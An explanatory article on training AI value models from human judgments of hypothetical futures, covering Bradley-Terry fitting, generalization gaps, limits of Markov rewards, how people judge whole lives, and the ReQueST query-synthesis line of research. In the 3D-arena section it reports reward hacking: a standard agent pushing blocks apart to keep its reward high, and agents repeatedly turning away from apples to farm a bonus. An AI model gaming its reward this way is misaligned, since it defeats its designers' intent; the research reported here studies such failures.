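# Training AI value models on human judgments of hypothetical futures

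## Why ask people to judge futures that do not exist

A value model predicts how good people would find an outcome or a course of events. Developers train it on human judgments and use its scores to steer another AI system. Machine-learning papers usually call it a reward model, and its best-known use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training technique that became famous with ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they optimise the language model so that its answers score well.

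The human judgments used to train value models almost always concern something that already exists, such as two answers on a screen. An AI system with enough influence over the world could bring about situations that nobody has rated, and the value model would still return a score for each of them. One proposed remedy is to describe, simulate or narrate such situations in advance, ask people to judge them, and train the value model on their judgments.

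### Learning from comparisons

A judge (anyone who rates or compares options for training) sees two options, A and B, and picks one. The value model gives each option a number, V(A) and V(B), and a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns the two numbers into a probability that the judge picks A:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(V(B) − V(A)))

Lambert derives the formula by assuming that each option has a hidden positive strength and that judges pick A with a probability equal to A's share of the two strengths combined. Writing each strength as e^V then gives the formula after a line of algebra.

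Suppose V(A) is 2 and V(B) is 1. Then exp(−1) is about 0.37, and P is 1/1.37, or about 0.73, so about 73 of 100 judges should pick A. With equal scores, 50 should pick A, and if A's score is 3 higher, about 95 should. Training infers the scores from judges' choices. The model starts with more or less arbitrary scores, and for each comparison it gets a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the judge's actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the judge picked A and 1.31 if the judge picked B. The training algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's weights to lower the average penalty, which raises the scores of chosen options and lowers those of rejected ones.

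The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing, and the scale has no fixed zero. A value model trained only on comparisons can rank one option above another, but it can't learn whether either is acceptable. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that a different constant could be added to the scores for each question put to a chatbot without changing the fit to the data. Comparing two plans for Lagos with each other, and two plans for Oslo with each other, does not by itself determine how a plan for Lagos scores against one for Oslo.

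The formula also treats people as noisy maximisers of some quantity that they already have in their heads. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) disputes this, arguing that people construct preferences out of reasons and values, and that the result shifts with how a question is worded even when the facts stay the same. This hardly matters when people compare two summaries of the same article, but a judge who has never thought about a situation may have no preference about it until somebody asks.

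### Where familiar cases run out

Here are three ways a city's history might go by 2080. In future A, machines do nearly all paid work and everyone receives an equal income. In future B, the law bars machines from most paid work, and incomes grow slowly. In future C, most people spend most of their waking hours in simulated worlds. The word "future" means the whole course of events over time, and the city's state in 2080 is only the end of it.

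Suppose that developers train two value models on comparisons of present-day households, all of which live on what they earn. The first model learns to score income, and the second learns to score only income from the household's own work. Both models give the same answers on the training data. For example, when comparing a household that earns 3 units with one that earns 5, both give the richer household an 88% chance of being the judge's choice. Now suppose the models compare two futures for the city, where a typical household in future A receives 8 units without earning any of them and one in future B earns 4. The first model gives A a 98% chance against B, and the second gives it 2%. Even a million more comparisons of working households would not help the developers decide which model to trust. Neither model has learned anything relevant to future C, because every pleasant afternoon in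 the data took place in the physical world.

Future A is off-distribution, meaning it is unlike the cases the model was trained on. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the same difficulty with the trolley problem, in which a train will hit people on its track unless the driver diverts it onto another. Suppose one value model favors whichever choice causes the fewest deaths, while another rules out steering the train into anybody. The two models lead to the same choice in the common cases, when one track is empty or the current track has fewer people than the other. They differ only when both tracks have people on them and the current track has more.

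Eisenstein and colleagues showed that real value models can agree on familiar data and disagree on new data. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. On familiar comparisons of Reddit summaries, the 25 smallest models averaged 65.8% accuracy with a standard deviation of just 0.3 points, so a developer would have had no grounds for choosing among them. But when each model chose the best of 16 newly generated texts, two models from different pretraining runs chose different texts more than half the time. Some of that disagreement could reflect near-ties between similar texts, but models from one pretraining run also gave the texts chosen by models from another run markedly lower scores than those models did. The gap persisted as the models grew from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. These models are small by current standards,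 but new summaries are also much closer to the training data than a city in 2080 would be.

Newer work gives little reason to think the difficulty has gone away. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested 24 reward models on ranking responses for users with differing preferences. The best model picked the right response from a set of candidates 49.27% of the time. The test varies the users but uses ordinary situations, so it bears only indirectly on hypothetical futures. *GIFT* (2026) describes a closer analogue in robotics, where demonstrations that cover only some of the possible situations can yield a reward function that explains every demonstration but still misses what the person wanted.

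A model may show no uncertainty on inputs unlike its training data. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that common neural networks extrapolate linearly far from their training data, so estimated reward approaches plus or minus infinity for extreme inputs. An AI system that searches for high scores will tend to find such inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the resulting loss of accuracy the reward-model generalization gap, meaning that the model predicts preferences less accurately on the optimised system's outputs than on its training data.

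### Could an AI work it out, or wait and see?

Asking people about imaginary cities is a lot of trouble, and one of the two obvious ways to avoid it is to infer their values instead. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) acknowledges a difficulty with this, which he calls the value generalization problem. People can communicate only some of their values, and a learned model can match all of those while leaving the rest undetermined. He adds that the problem grows with the AI's power. A system that can reshape a society needs to be right about nearly everything, not just which song to play next.

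But he thinks that people's values are coherent enough for an AI to infer the missing ones. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because a scorpion threatens health and people value health. In his formula, the value of an outcome is its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to other things the person cares about. If having the flu is worth −10 to someone, and a vaccine cuts the risk from 30% to 10%, then the vaccine is worth 2 to that person, even if they have never expressed a view on vaccines. The same reasoning applies to unprecedented catastrophes, because they destroy things that people are already known to value.

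This argument works well for scorpions and catastrophes, but it helps much less with the three futures, where the disagreement is about the intrinsic term. The equal income in future A replaces work if people value work only for the wage, but not if they also value it for itself. Today the wage and the work nearly always come together, so behaviour gives little evidence of which one people want. Early retirees and heirs provide some evidence, although they live among neighbours who still have jobs. De Font-Reaulx's paper contains no experiment, and it would take one to find out how much this kind of inference can establish before researchers have to ask people.

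The alternative is to let things happen and measure how people fare. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, argue that alignment practice still relies on real-time judgments of single responses, which miss delayed and cumulative harm. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose early productivity gains from AI came with a gradual loss of expertise, which no rating of a single answer would have picked up. They want alignment to draw on long-term evidence, but concede that diary studies and panels are hard to scale, that researchers struggle to trace an effect back to a particular model behaviour, and that the findings generally arrive after developers have built the model. A late finding can still improve the next version of a chatbot, but it is harder to revise a city that has spent thirty years turning into future C.

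### The procedure

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* argued in 2018 that feedback on what has already occurred is only reactive, and suggested that a generative model could create hypothetical scenarios so that people could mark the bad ones before they happen. This procedure has six steps when applied to whole futures.

1. A generator (a person, a language model or a simulator) produces futures. It might write out the three histories of the city, along with several hundred others.
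2. Somebody, or some formula, chooses which of them to show. Judges have limited time, and some comparisons are more informative than others.
3. The organisers present each chosen future through a description, which may be a page of text, a set of images, a video or a simulation that the judge can walk around in. Any description leaves most of the future out.
4. Judges answer queries. A query is a single request for a judgment, such as "A or B?"
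5. Developers fit the value model to the answers, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula.
6. An AI system uses the model to choose actions. Before it advises the city council on an automation law, say, it predicts where each version of the law would lead, scores the predicted futures, and recommends the version with the highest score.

The steps can run in a loop, with the current value model helping to choose the next round of queries. Reddy and colleagues did this at small scale with synthesised behaviour, using simulated users instead of people.

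The fitting step lets a value model predict comparisons that no judge has made. If 60 of 100 judges choose B over A, and 70 of 100 choose A over C, the formula gives a score gap of 0.41 between B and A and 0.85 between A and C. The gaps add up to about 1.25, so the model predicts that about 78 of 100 judges would choose B over C. Such predictions make a value model useful, because nobody can ask judges about every pair of futures. But they assume that each future has one score, whichever future it is compared with. If only 55 of 100 judges chose B over C when asked, no three scores would reproduce all three results.

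### What makes it hard

The most obvious difficulty is the amount of reading. If futures for the city differed in just twenty yes-or-no respects, there would be 1,048,576 of them, and reading each one once, at ten minutes apiece, would take about 175,000 hours. The value model is meant to make most of that reading unnecessary, but somebody still has to decide which futures are safe to skip. For comparison, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* estimated that annotating every film over forty minutes in the Internet Movie Database, some 500,000 hours of footage, would cost about $50 million at wages of $10 an hour.

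Judges also react only to a description of future C, such as a paragraph or a film, and the way it is described can change their verdict. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* anticipated part of this problem. It warned that generated video of unvisited situations might miss important details or make no sense to people, and suggested natural language instead, since people already learn about bad outcomes through stories. But language can leave out important details too. "Most people spend most of their waking hours in simulated worlds" doesn't specify whether they can leave, who runs the servers, or whether they still visit their families. Each judge will fill in those details differently, and the value model receives only the final choice.

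The last difficulty is that whoever runs the first two steps of the procedure decides which questions judges answer. This matters more because the scale has no zero. If the organisers show only A and C, a judge who finds both appalling still has to choose, and the fitting step treats that choice the same as an enthusiastic one. Future B, which the judge might have preferred to either, gets whatever score the model extrapolates.

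## Judging whole futures instead of single moments

Two cities can reach the same jobs, incomes and buildings in 2080 through different histories. In one, residents voted step by step to hand paid work over to machines. In the other, a single company bought every employer and dismissed everyone within a month. A judge who looks only at the cities in 2080 has to rate them equally good, but one with preferences over whole futures can favor the city that voted. Reinforcement-learning papers call a future a trajectory, written τ, which is a sequence of states and actions. U(τ) stands for how good a person considers that trajectory to be.

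### Proposals that aim at whole futures

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences and start out unsure what those preferences are. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he explains what he means by a preference with a thought experiment. A person watches two films of lives they might lead, detailed and broad enough to amount to a virtual experience, then picks the life they would rather have or declares a tie. Russell expects machines to learn mainly from what people do, but machines can't observe what people do in futures that haven't happened.

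Daniel Dewey had already designed an agent around whole histories in *Learning What to Value* (2011). He worried that an ordinary reinforcement learner would go on maximising its rewards where these diverge from what people value. As the LessWrong article *value learning* explains, his agent instead considers all possible utility functions and weights them by their probabilities. Each candidate U scores a complete history of the agent's dealings with its environment, and the agent takes the weighted average:

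score(τ) = sum over all U of P(U | τ) × U(τ)

The answer to a query is part of that history, so it shifts the weights. Suppose the agent assigns 50% probability to each of the two value models from the city example. The model that scores only earned income gives a 98% chance that a judge chooses future B over future A, and the other gives 2%. If a judge chooses B, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the earned-income model to 98%. This assumes that the correct value model is among the candidates and that the judge was thinking of the same future as the developers.

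Hibbard's *Decision Support for Safe AI Design* proposes having people look at invented futures, which neither Russell's nor Dewey's approach requires. A system would simulate and visualise the consequences of an AI design so that the designers could search them for risks to people. The simulations don't have to be accurate, because they are meant to show the futures that the design predicts will fulfil its motivations. Suppose designers tell an AI to maximise the number of residents who report being happy, and the simulation shows a city of people in headsets filling in surveys. Real events would no doubt go differently, but the designers have learned what the AI would be trying to bring about. In Hibbard's proposal the designers explore the futures themselves, and fitting a value model to many people's judgments would be a further step.

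### What a running total cannot express

Most reinforcement-learning systems receive a reward at each step and add the rewards up, often counting later ones for less, rather than scoring a trajectory as a whole. The reward hypothesis is the claim that such sums can capture any goal, but a small example casts doubt on it.

The city's next forty years consist of two twenty-year periods. In each period, either machines do the paid work (P) or people do (Q). One judge has little preference between P and Q but hates a switch from one to the other, because it leaves a generation trained for a life that no longer exists. So the judge prefers PP and QQ to both PQ and QP. Let r1 be the reward for the first period and r2 the reward for the second.

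- PP beats PQ, so r1(P) + r2(P) > r1(P) + r2(Q), and therefore r2(P) > r2(Q).
- QQ beats QP, so r1(Q) + r2(Q) > r1(Q) + r2(P), and therefore r2(Q) > r2(P).

The two inequalities can't both be true, so no choice of rewards reproduces the judge's preferences. Discounting the second period doesn't help, because it multiplies r2 by a positive number, which changes neither inequality.

Developers who fitted such a model would get no error message. If 100 judges all felt this way and each compared PP and QQ with PQ and QP, the best-fitting rewards would make all four futures equal. The model would then predict a 50-50 split on four comparisons where the judges were unanimous, and recruiting another thousand judges would not change that prediction.

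Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved a general version in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action, and perhaps the next state. They considered three ways a designer might say what she wants: a set of acceptable policies (a policy is a rule that fixes an action for each state), a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. For each, they found cases that no Markov reward can express. Their trajectory example has the structure of the city example with the tastes reversed, since the good trajectories take different actions in the two states and the bad ones repeat the same action. Changing the discount rate or how actions lead from one state to another doesn't help.

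The theorem only shows that such cases exist, so Abel and colleagues also estimated how common they are. They used very small environments, typically with four states and three actions. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and tested whether any reward function could express each set. In nearly every setting, some sets could not be expressed, and there were more of these when the acceptable policies were less alike. The exact proportions mean little here, because random sets of policies are not much like anything people want from a city.

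Developers could use the test to check whether any moment-by-moment reward fits one judge's answers. Each comparison between two trajectories becomes a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and a standard technique, linear programming, either finds rewards that satisfy every inequality or shows that none exist. Developers would first have to reduce the city to a finite list of states, and a judge who contradicts herself would fail the test for reasons unrelated to time.

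For unprecedented futures, I would worry more about another of Abel and colleagues' theorems.

Some tasks can be expressed by a reward function in each of several environments, but not by the same reward function in all of them. There may therefore be no reward function that captures what people want both from today's cities and from a city run by machines. The designer has to know which environment the agent will act in, which is hard when an AI system transforms its environment.

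*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes limits to these results. The results concern rewards that use the same states as the environment, and one of the counterexamples involves two policies that differ only in a state neither reaches. It seems to matter little if a reward can't distinguish those policies. But PP and PQ differ in what happens to everyone in the city.

The usual fix is to include history in the state. The second period then has four possible states (machines after machines, machines after people, and so on), and a reward of 1 for staying put and 0 for switching matches the judge's preferences. But the model needs more numbers as the history gets longer. If the city could be in P or Q in each of thirty years, a moment-by-moment model would need at most 60 numbers, while a model whose state includes the full history would need 1,073,741,824 for the final year alone.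 Abel and colleagues call this the curse of dimensionality, and it was one of their reasons for studying Markov rewards. A shorter history, such as the current condition plus the number of switches so far, would require far fewer numbers. But then the developers must already know that switches matter, which is the sort of thing they were hoping to learn from the judges.

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that a reward with several components can always characterise a given set of deterministic policies. Two totals are enough for the city. One adds 1 for P in the first period and subtracts 1 for P in the second, and the other does the reverse. A rule that rejects any future in which either total ends below zero accepts PP and QQ and rejects PQ and QP. This rule sorts futures into acceptable and unacceptable without ranking them, and the paper leaves preferences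 over trajectories to future work.

A value model that reads a whole future and returns one number avoids the contradiction, because it doesn't add up scores for separate moments. But it is harder for an AI system to learn from, because the system gets a single score for forty simulated years, with no indication of which of its thousands of decisions raised or lowered it.

### How people judge whole lives

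People judge whole lives in ways that a sum of good years would not predict. Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001) asked participants to rate lives from brief written accounts, including that of a woman called Jen. Margin Notes' *Life as a Story*, a summary of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's discussion of the experiment, reports that doubling Jen's happy life from 30 to 60 years had no effect on how desirable it seemed. Adding five slightly happy years to a very happy life lowered the rating of its total happiness.

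If a very happy year is worth 10 points and a slightly happy one 4, sixty very happy years total 600 points. Adding five slightly happy years raises the total to 620, so the longer life should be rated higher. But the average per year falls from 10 to about 9.5, and the ratings followed the average. A model that adds up years could fit the ratings only by giving very happy years a value of zero and slightly happy years a negative value. An AI system using those values would gain nothing by prolonging a very happy life and would count a mildly pleasant retirement as a loss. Scoring the life as a whole doesn't remove the problem, because a model that matched the ratings perfectly would still score Jen's life higher without the five extra years.

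These ratings could be called mistakes, and *Living, and Thinking About It* makes that argument about pain. It compares a short painful trial with a longer one that adds a period of diminishing pain. The longer trial is worse to live through, but people remember it as less bad because memory depends heavily on the worst moment and the last one. On this account, choosing to repeat the longer trial is misguided.

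The philosopher David Velleman also rejects adding up momentary well-being, but he thinks people have good reasons to reject it. In *Well-Being and Time* he describes two lives with equal sums of momentary well-being. One climbs from a deprived childhood to a peaceful old age, and the other slides from early triumph into misery. He thinks most people would find the climbing life better. If well-being did add up, fifteen good years would count the same whatever came later, and a biography's opening chapters would already limit how well or badly the life could turn out, but people don't read biographies that way.

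He thinks later events change the meaning of earlier ones, not that late happiness simply counts for more. A politician's years of struggle might end in an election victory or in a lottery win that lets him retire young. Even if both leave him equally well off from day to day, the victory makes the struggle worthwhile, and the lottery win makes it unnecessary. Similarly, ten bad years of marriage can become the foundation of a happy marriage, or a waste if happiness comes in a second marriage instead.

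Other philosophers accept the intuition but dispute its explanation. Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, asks what best explains why shape matters, and *It's Not the Slope that Matters* argues that people may be responding to features that often accompany an upward slope. The disagreement matters in practice because, if a value model learned to reward the slope itself, an AI system could score well by holding back good things until people were old.

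People's ratings of a life can depend on events after the person's death, which change none of the moments the person lived through. In Rozin and Stellar's *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives* (2009), 68 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 18 short life stories from 0 to 100. In one, Alex discovers a drug at 35 and enjoys the world's praise until he dies at 75. The students gave this life an average goodness rating of 86.0. In a version where the drug turned out after his death to cause birth defects, the rating fell to 57.9. Jose, a political activist, dies in prison after forty years in terrible conditions. His rating rose from 24.6 to 46.1 when the story added that he became a national hero after his death. The students rated one ordinary life twice as a check, and its average changed by only 2.9 points.

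The addition changes nothing that Alex or Jose ever felt. Lowering Alex's goodness rating is still defensible, since the harm to the babies is part of what he did with his life. But the students also lowered their rating of the total happiness in his life, from 84.8 to 71.7, which is hard to defend when he died before anyone knew. Rozin and Stellar suggest that the students' general impression affected their happiness ratings, or that they couldn't set aside something Alex never knew. To check whether students were just rewarding engaging stories, they had a separate group of 38 rate how engaging each story was. Those ratings had almost no correlation with the goodness of the lives (0.06). These results come from undergraduates at one university and just two pairs of stories, so the sizes of the shifts may not carry over to other judges.

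So the same students gave one answer that can be reasonably defended and another that looks like an error. Both would enter the training data as numbers between 0 and 100, and a developer could not tell from the numbers which one was the apparent error.

### A description is not a future

In Russell's thought experiment, the films are detailed enough to settle the matter. An actual judge gets a description d and has to imagine the rest. If the judge is reasonable, the rating is an average over the futures that d might stand for, weighted by how likely the judge thinks each one is:

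rating of d = E[U(τ) | d] = sum over all τ of P(τ | d) × U(τ)

The one-sentence account of future C leaves unclear whether people are free to leave. Suppose that two judges, Ana and Ben, would both rate this future 70 if people could leave whenever they liked and 10 if they couldn't. Ana thinks there is an 80% chance that they can leave, so she rates it 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 10 = 58. Ben thinks there is a 30% chance, so he rates it 28. Their ratings differ because they imagine different futures, even though they agree completely about what is good. If both rate future B at 45, Ana will tend to choose C and Ben will tend to choose B, and the fitting step will treat this as a tie. Adding more judges would give a more precise average of what people imagine, but that average may not match any future that anybody could bring about.

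People can also give the same rating for unrelated reasons. Chloe, like Ben, rates the simulated world 28, but she is certain that people can leave and thinks life there is poor anyway. Developers can tell the two apart by adding a sentence to the description saying that anyone may leave at any time. Ben's rating then rises to 70, while Chloe's stays at 28.

Velleman describes a similar shift. He imagines offering a politician, who knows nothing about his own life, ten years of success in either his thirties or his fifties, and suspects that the man wouldn't care. The man would have a strong preference only if he were told that the later success would cap a slow rise and the earlier one would come before a sudden decline. In terms of the formula, the value of the short offer is an average over many careers, and the extra detail rules most of them out. Alex's 86.0 is a similar average. Nothing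 in his story up to his death ruled out birth defects, but few students can have given them much weight.

Judges may also ignore what a description does say. Velleman considers the objection that people who prefer the climbing life silently refuse to believe that the two sums are equal, perhaps because they assume that joys and miseries are more intense in maturity. He doubts this and says that people asked for their reasons would more likely say that a life that gets better beats one that gets worse, but he offers no data. In the formula, a judge who refused to believe the sums were equal would be giving weight to futures that contradict d.

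The formula generously assumes that U exists before anyone asks judges for a rating. If Tan and colleagues are right that people construct their preferences as they answer, the wording of d can change U as well as P(τ | d), so a change in rating could come from either or both. A search for highly rated futures will also favor descriptions that leave out the locked door.

Developers could ask judges to write down what they assumed, which would have revealed the difference between Ana and Ben in a minute or so. This would miss assumptions that judges don't notice they are making. For example, a judge who has never imagined a simulated world without an exit is unlikely to mention that the one they are picturing has an exit.

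## Training a value model on synthesised behaviour

In 2019, Reddy and colleagues built ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation), a system that carries out the first two steps of the procedure by producing futures and choosing which ones to show judges. Its futures are brief episodes in which a toy car drives round a track or a dot crosses a map, and its neural networks are tiny by current standards. But it covers the whole procedure and is small enough to follow in full.

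### How ReQueST works

ReQueST begins with a program taking random actions in a training environment, with no human judging them. The developers fit a generative model to the recordings. The model learns which states an episode can start from and which state is likely to follow any given state and action. Researchers now usually call this kind of model a world model. Multiplying the probability of the first state by the probability of each later step gives p(τ), an estimate of how likely the whole trajectory τ is.

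ReQueST then constructs a query by searching for the trajectory that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here J is an acquisition function, which scores how useful it would be to ask a judge about τ. The second term penalises unlikely trajectories, and the developers choose λ to set the size of the penalty. The search repeatedly adjusts the states and actions in the direction that raises the total, so it can produce a trajectory that appears in no recording.

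The judge labels each step of the trajectory good, unsafe or neutral, and the developers decide beforehand how many points each label is worth. In a car-racing game, a good step was worth 10 points and an unsafe one −1, because Reddy and colleagues didn't want an overcautious driver. In a navigation task, a good step was worth 1 and an unsafe one −10. So the value model's trade-off between good and unsafe steps reflects the developers' opinion rather than the judge's.

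Four neural networks then learn to predict the labels from the same data, each starting from different random weights, and the value model averages their predictions. ReQueST uses the updated model to construct new queries and repeats the loop until the judge is satisfied with what the model has learned. An agent acts in the environment only after the loop ends. It searches for the sequence of actions whose predicted consequences score best, takes the first action and plans again.

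### Four ways to choose a query

Ideally, J would measure how much the judge's answer to a query would improve the deployed agent's performance. Nobody can compute that, because it requires averaging over all possible trajectories and knowing where the agent will be deployed. Reddy and colleagues use four substitutes, and each round of the loop produces one query from each.

One substitute is disagreement among the four networks. In the trolley problem, suppose two of the networks have learned to count deaths and two have learned to forbid steering into anybody, and the step in question diverts the train into one person to spare five. Two networks give this step a 90% chance of the label "good" and a 10% chance of "unsafe", and the other two give the reverse, so the average is 50-50. ReQueST measures how far each network is from that average with a standard formula, the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

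0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.37

When one track is empty, all four networks give nearly the same answer, so their disagreement is about zero. It is also zero if every network answers 50-50, because the answers still match. The search therefore favours the dilemma, which rarely occurs but would reveal to the developers which rule the judge follows. The trolley problem is only an illustration, and none of the experiments used it.

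Another query shows the judge the behaviour that the value model currently rates highest. Some of it won't deserve its rating, and the judge can mark down those cases before any agent acts on them. If the developers of the city model had ended up with the version that scores only income, this query might show a very rich city with no other good qualities.

The query for the lowest predicted reward adds examples of danger, which are scarce in ordinary recordings, and lets the judge check that the model is right about what is dangerous. Reddy and colleagues report that this query helped in practice, but don't claim that it approximates the value of an answer. The remaining query selects the most novel trajectory, the one furthest from everything the judge has already labelled, whatever its score. It is most useful early on, when the networks are barely trained and their disagreement is a poor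 guide to what they have missed.

### Tests with simulated judges

The judges in these experiments were programs that labelled each step by a known rule. In the first of three tasks, the value model trained on handwritten digits from 5 to 9 and then had to recognise 0 to 4. In the second, a dot had to reach a goal in the lower left of a square map without entering a trap in the upper right. The third was a car-racing video game seen from above.

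In the navigation task, the dot started in the lower left corner during training, far from the trap. At test time it started in the upper right corner and had to get around the trap to reach the goal. Two comparison systems were trained only on labels of real trajectories from the training environment, produced either at random or by an agent pursuing the current value model's rewards. These trajectories hardly ever reached the trap, so the comparison systems recognised none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's value model recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap.

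Querying for the highest predicted reward also helped correct a mistake on this task. The initial demonstrations contained neutral states in the corner and good states a little further up and to the right, inside the goal. The value model extrapolated that states even further up and to the right would also be good. The first highest-reward queries were therefore in the far corner. The simulated judge labelled them neutral, and the model stopped making the mistake.

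But the researchers had already supplied the generator with the unfamiliar cases. On the navigation task, they wrote the rules of movement by hand, and each query was a single jump from the starting corner to any point on the map. On the digits task, they trained the generative model on all ten digits, including the five missing from the value model's training environment. Nobody can do this for the city, because there are no recordings from 2080.

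ReQueST also did only about as well as the comparison systems, or worse, on these two tasks when the test conditions matched the training conditions. Labels on real trajectories are more useful when the agent will face the same situations again. But ReQueST beat the comparison systems at car racing, where the starting conditions never changed, mostly because the clips those systems used lacked variety and rarely showed the car leaving the road.

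No acquisition function was the most useful on every task. Removing the disagreement function hurt performance on digits and navigation, while removing the lowest-reward query hurt performance most in car racing. Novelty helped with digits at first but later wasted queries on images similar to digits already in the data. Training with all the functions still took fewer queries than training on random samples from the generative model.

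### Realistic or informative

The best value of λ varied too. A small trolley-problem example with invented numbers shows what λ does. The search has three candidate queries: an ordinary case with one track empty, the dilemma with people on both tracks, and a garbled image that no judge could make sense of. The networks disagree a lot about the garbled image because they were not trained on anything like it. The last three columns give each query's total, J + λ log p, for three values of λ.

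| Query | J | log p | λ = 0 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One track empty | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| People on both tracks | 0.37 | −7 | 0.37 | 0.30 | −0.33 |
| Garbled image | 0.60 | −40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.40 |

The search picks the garbled image when there is no penalty and the ordinary case, which teaches the model nothing, when the penalty is heavy. It picks the dilemma only when the penalty weight λ is between about 0.007 and 0.06.

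An intermediate λ worked best for digits. For navigation, Reddy and colleagues tested only the two extremes, and λ = 0 won on a task they had designed to favour it. In car racing, the strictest setting was best. It let the search choose only the actions, and the world model filled in what followed. The racing game had similar situations in training and testing, so strange queries offered little benefit, and they are harder to label. With λ = 0, some queries drove the car to the white void at the edge of the map.

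A developer would therefore lower λ if deployment will look very different from the past, and raise it if judges struggle with odd queries. For the city's futures there are reasons to do both, because they are unlike anything on record and become harder to judge as they become more unfamiliar. The term log p(τ) also comes from records of past events, so it penalises future C for being unprecedented, even though its novelty is the reason for asking about it.

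### Human judges in a 3D arena

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested ReQueST with human judges in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*. Until then, it had worked only with simulated judges and simple two-dimensional tasks. Their agent sees an arena in first person and has to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version, the arena has no walls, and the agent can fall off the edge. In another, the distance between two red blocks sets the reward that a standard reinforcement-learning agent receives, so an agent that pushes the blocks is tampering with its own reward.

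Twenty contractors spent 160 person-hours exploring the arena, told to see as much of it as possible without falling off or touching the blocks. Rahtz and colleagues trained a world model on the resulting 15,000 trajectories. Judging its output took only 10 more person-hours. For each simulated clip, a contractor drew a curve with the mouse showing how well the agent was doing at each moment. The first 500 clips came from random actions, and the other 200 came from a search for clips that the first version of the value model would score highest or lowest. The agent's performance levelled off after roughly 250 of these curves.

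Training this way involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than standard reinforcement learning, and all of them were mistakes by contractors exploring the arena. At best, the standard agent fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. It became better at the task, eating all three apples while the ReQueST agent averaged two. But in the version with blocks, the standard agent pushed the blocks apart to keep its reward high and barely ate any apples.

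The most encouraging result for judging hypothetical futures is that the agents were about as safe as before when Rahtz and colleagues discarded every trajectory that contained an unsafe event, collected new sketches and trained everything again. This was probably because contractors marked down any approach to the edge, which let the value model learn about the danger without examples of falls. The approach works only when people can see that danger is near. The researchers give the counterexample of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where nothing looks wrong until the robot lets go.

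Contractors scored clips by the distance to the nearest apple, so the best policy under the value model alone would have been to walk up to an apple and stand there. The researchers therefore added a hand-written rule that gave the agent 100 points whenever the predicted score reached 0.7 and then dropped to 0.1 or below within 15 steps. The score drops this way when the agent eats an apple, because the apple vanishes, but also when the agent turns away from one. Agents sometimes turned away repeatedly to collect the bonus.

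The underlying problem was that the value model scored each frame separately. Eating an apple is a change from one frame to the next, which a score for a single frame can't capture. The same problem arose with the judge who hated the city switching between machine work and human work, though in that case each frame lasted twenty years.

The simulated clips were also blurry at times, and apples appeared and disappeared. Contractors were instructed to draw a zero when they couldn't make out what was happening. They also drew a zero when no apple was in view, so a zero in the training data could mean either "illegible" or "neither good nor bad".

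### Judging simulated behaviour since 2022

ReQueST needs a label for every step of a clip, which is slow. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) instead asks people to compare two simulated trajectories. The trajectories come from the robot's own planning, which samples many sequences of actions, keeps the best ones and samples again around them. Planning therefore already produces trajectories of varying quality, and including those from the early rounds means people don't have to choose between near-identical ones.

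In the closest recent successor, *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), a person produces the futures. The study returned to the car-racing game with real judges. A person drives inside the world model for five minutes, sometimes leaving the road on purpose, and then compares 500 pairs of clips from those drives. ReQueST took more than three minutes to synthesise each clip in this setup, so the judge would have waited four hours for the 75 clips used for its best overall model. The driven clips were also more varied. In a test that kept ReQueST's step-by-step labels and changed only the source of the clips, the driven clips led to higher game scores, though the difference was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.06).

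This saves a lot of time, but it gives up one of ReQueST's main advantages, since a driver will only visit situations they think of. ReQueST produced some kinds of clip that the driver did not. Kazantzidis and colleagues say that these probably show rare situations that the agent doesn't need to prioritise. That is reasonable for a racing game, but the trolley problem is also a rare situation, and it is the one that shows which rule the judge follows.

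Judges also give reasons for their choices. They first say whether each clip is safe. If only one is, it wins automatically, and the value model is trained to give that choice a probability of 100%. If both are safe, the judge picks the better one, and the target is 75%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, two scores that differ by ln 3, or about 1.1, give exactly 75%, so training on an ordinary preference stops widening the gap between the scores at that point, while training on a safety judgment keeps widening it. The resulting agents spent less time on the grass than agents trained on plain comparisons, but covered somewhat less distance.

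A second judge then answered the same 600 queries. Both judges skipped 172 of them, partly because the world model had produced visual errors. Of the queries both answered, they disagreed on 6 of 293 when at least one clip was unsafe and on 22 of 97 when both clips were safe. If these two judges are typical, people seem to agree much more about whether a car has left the road than about which of two safe drives is better. Choosing between futures A and B for the city is more like choosing between two safe drives.

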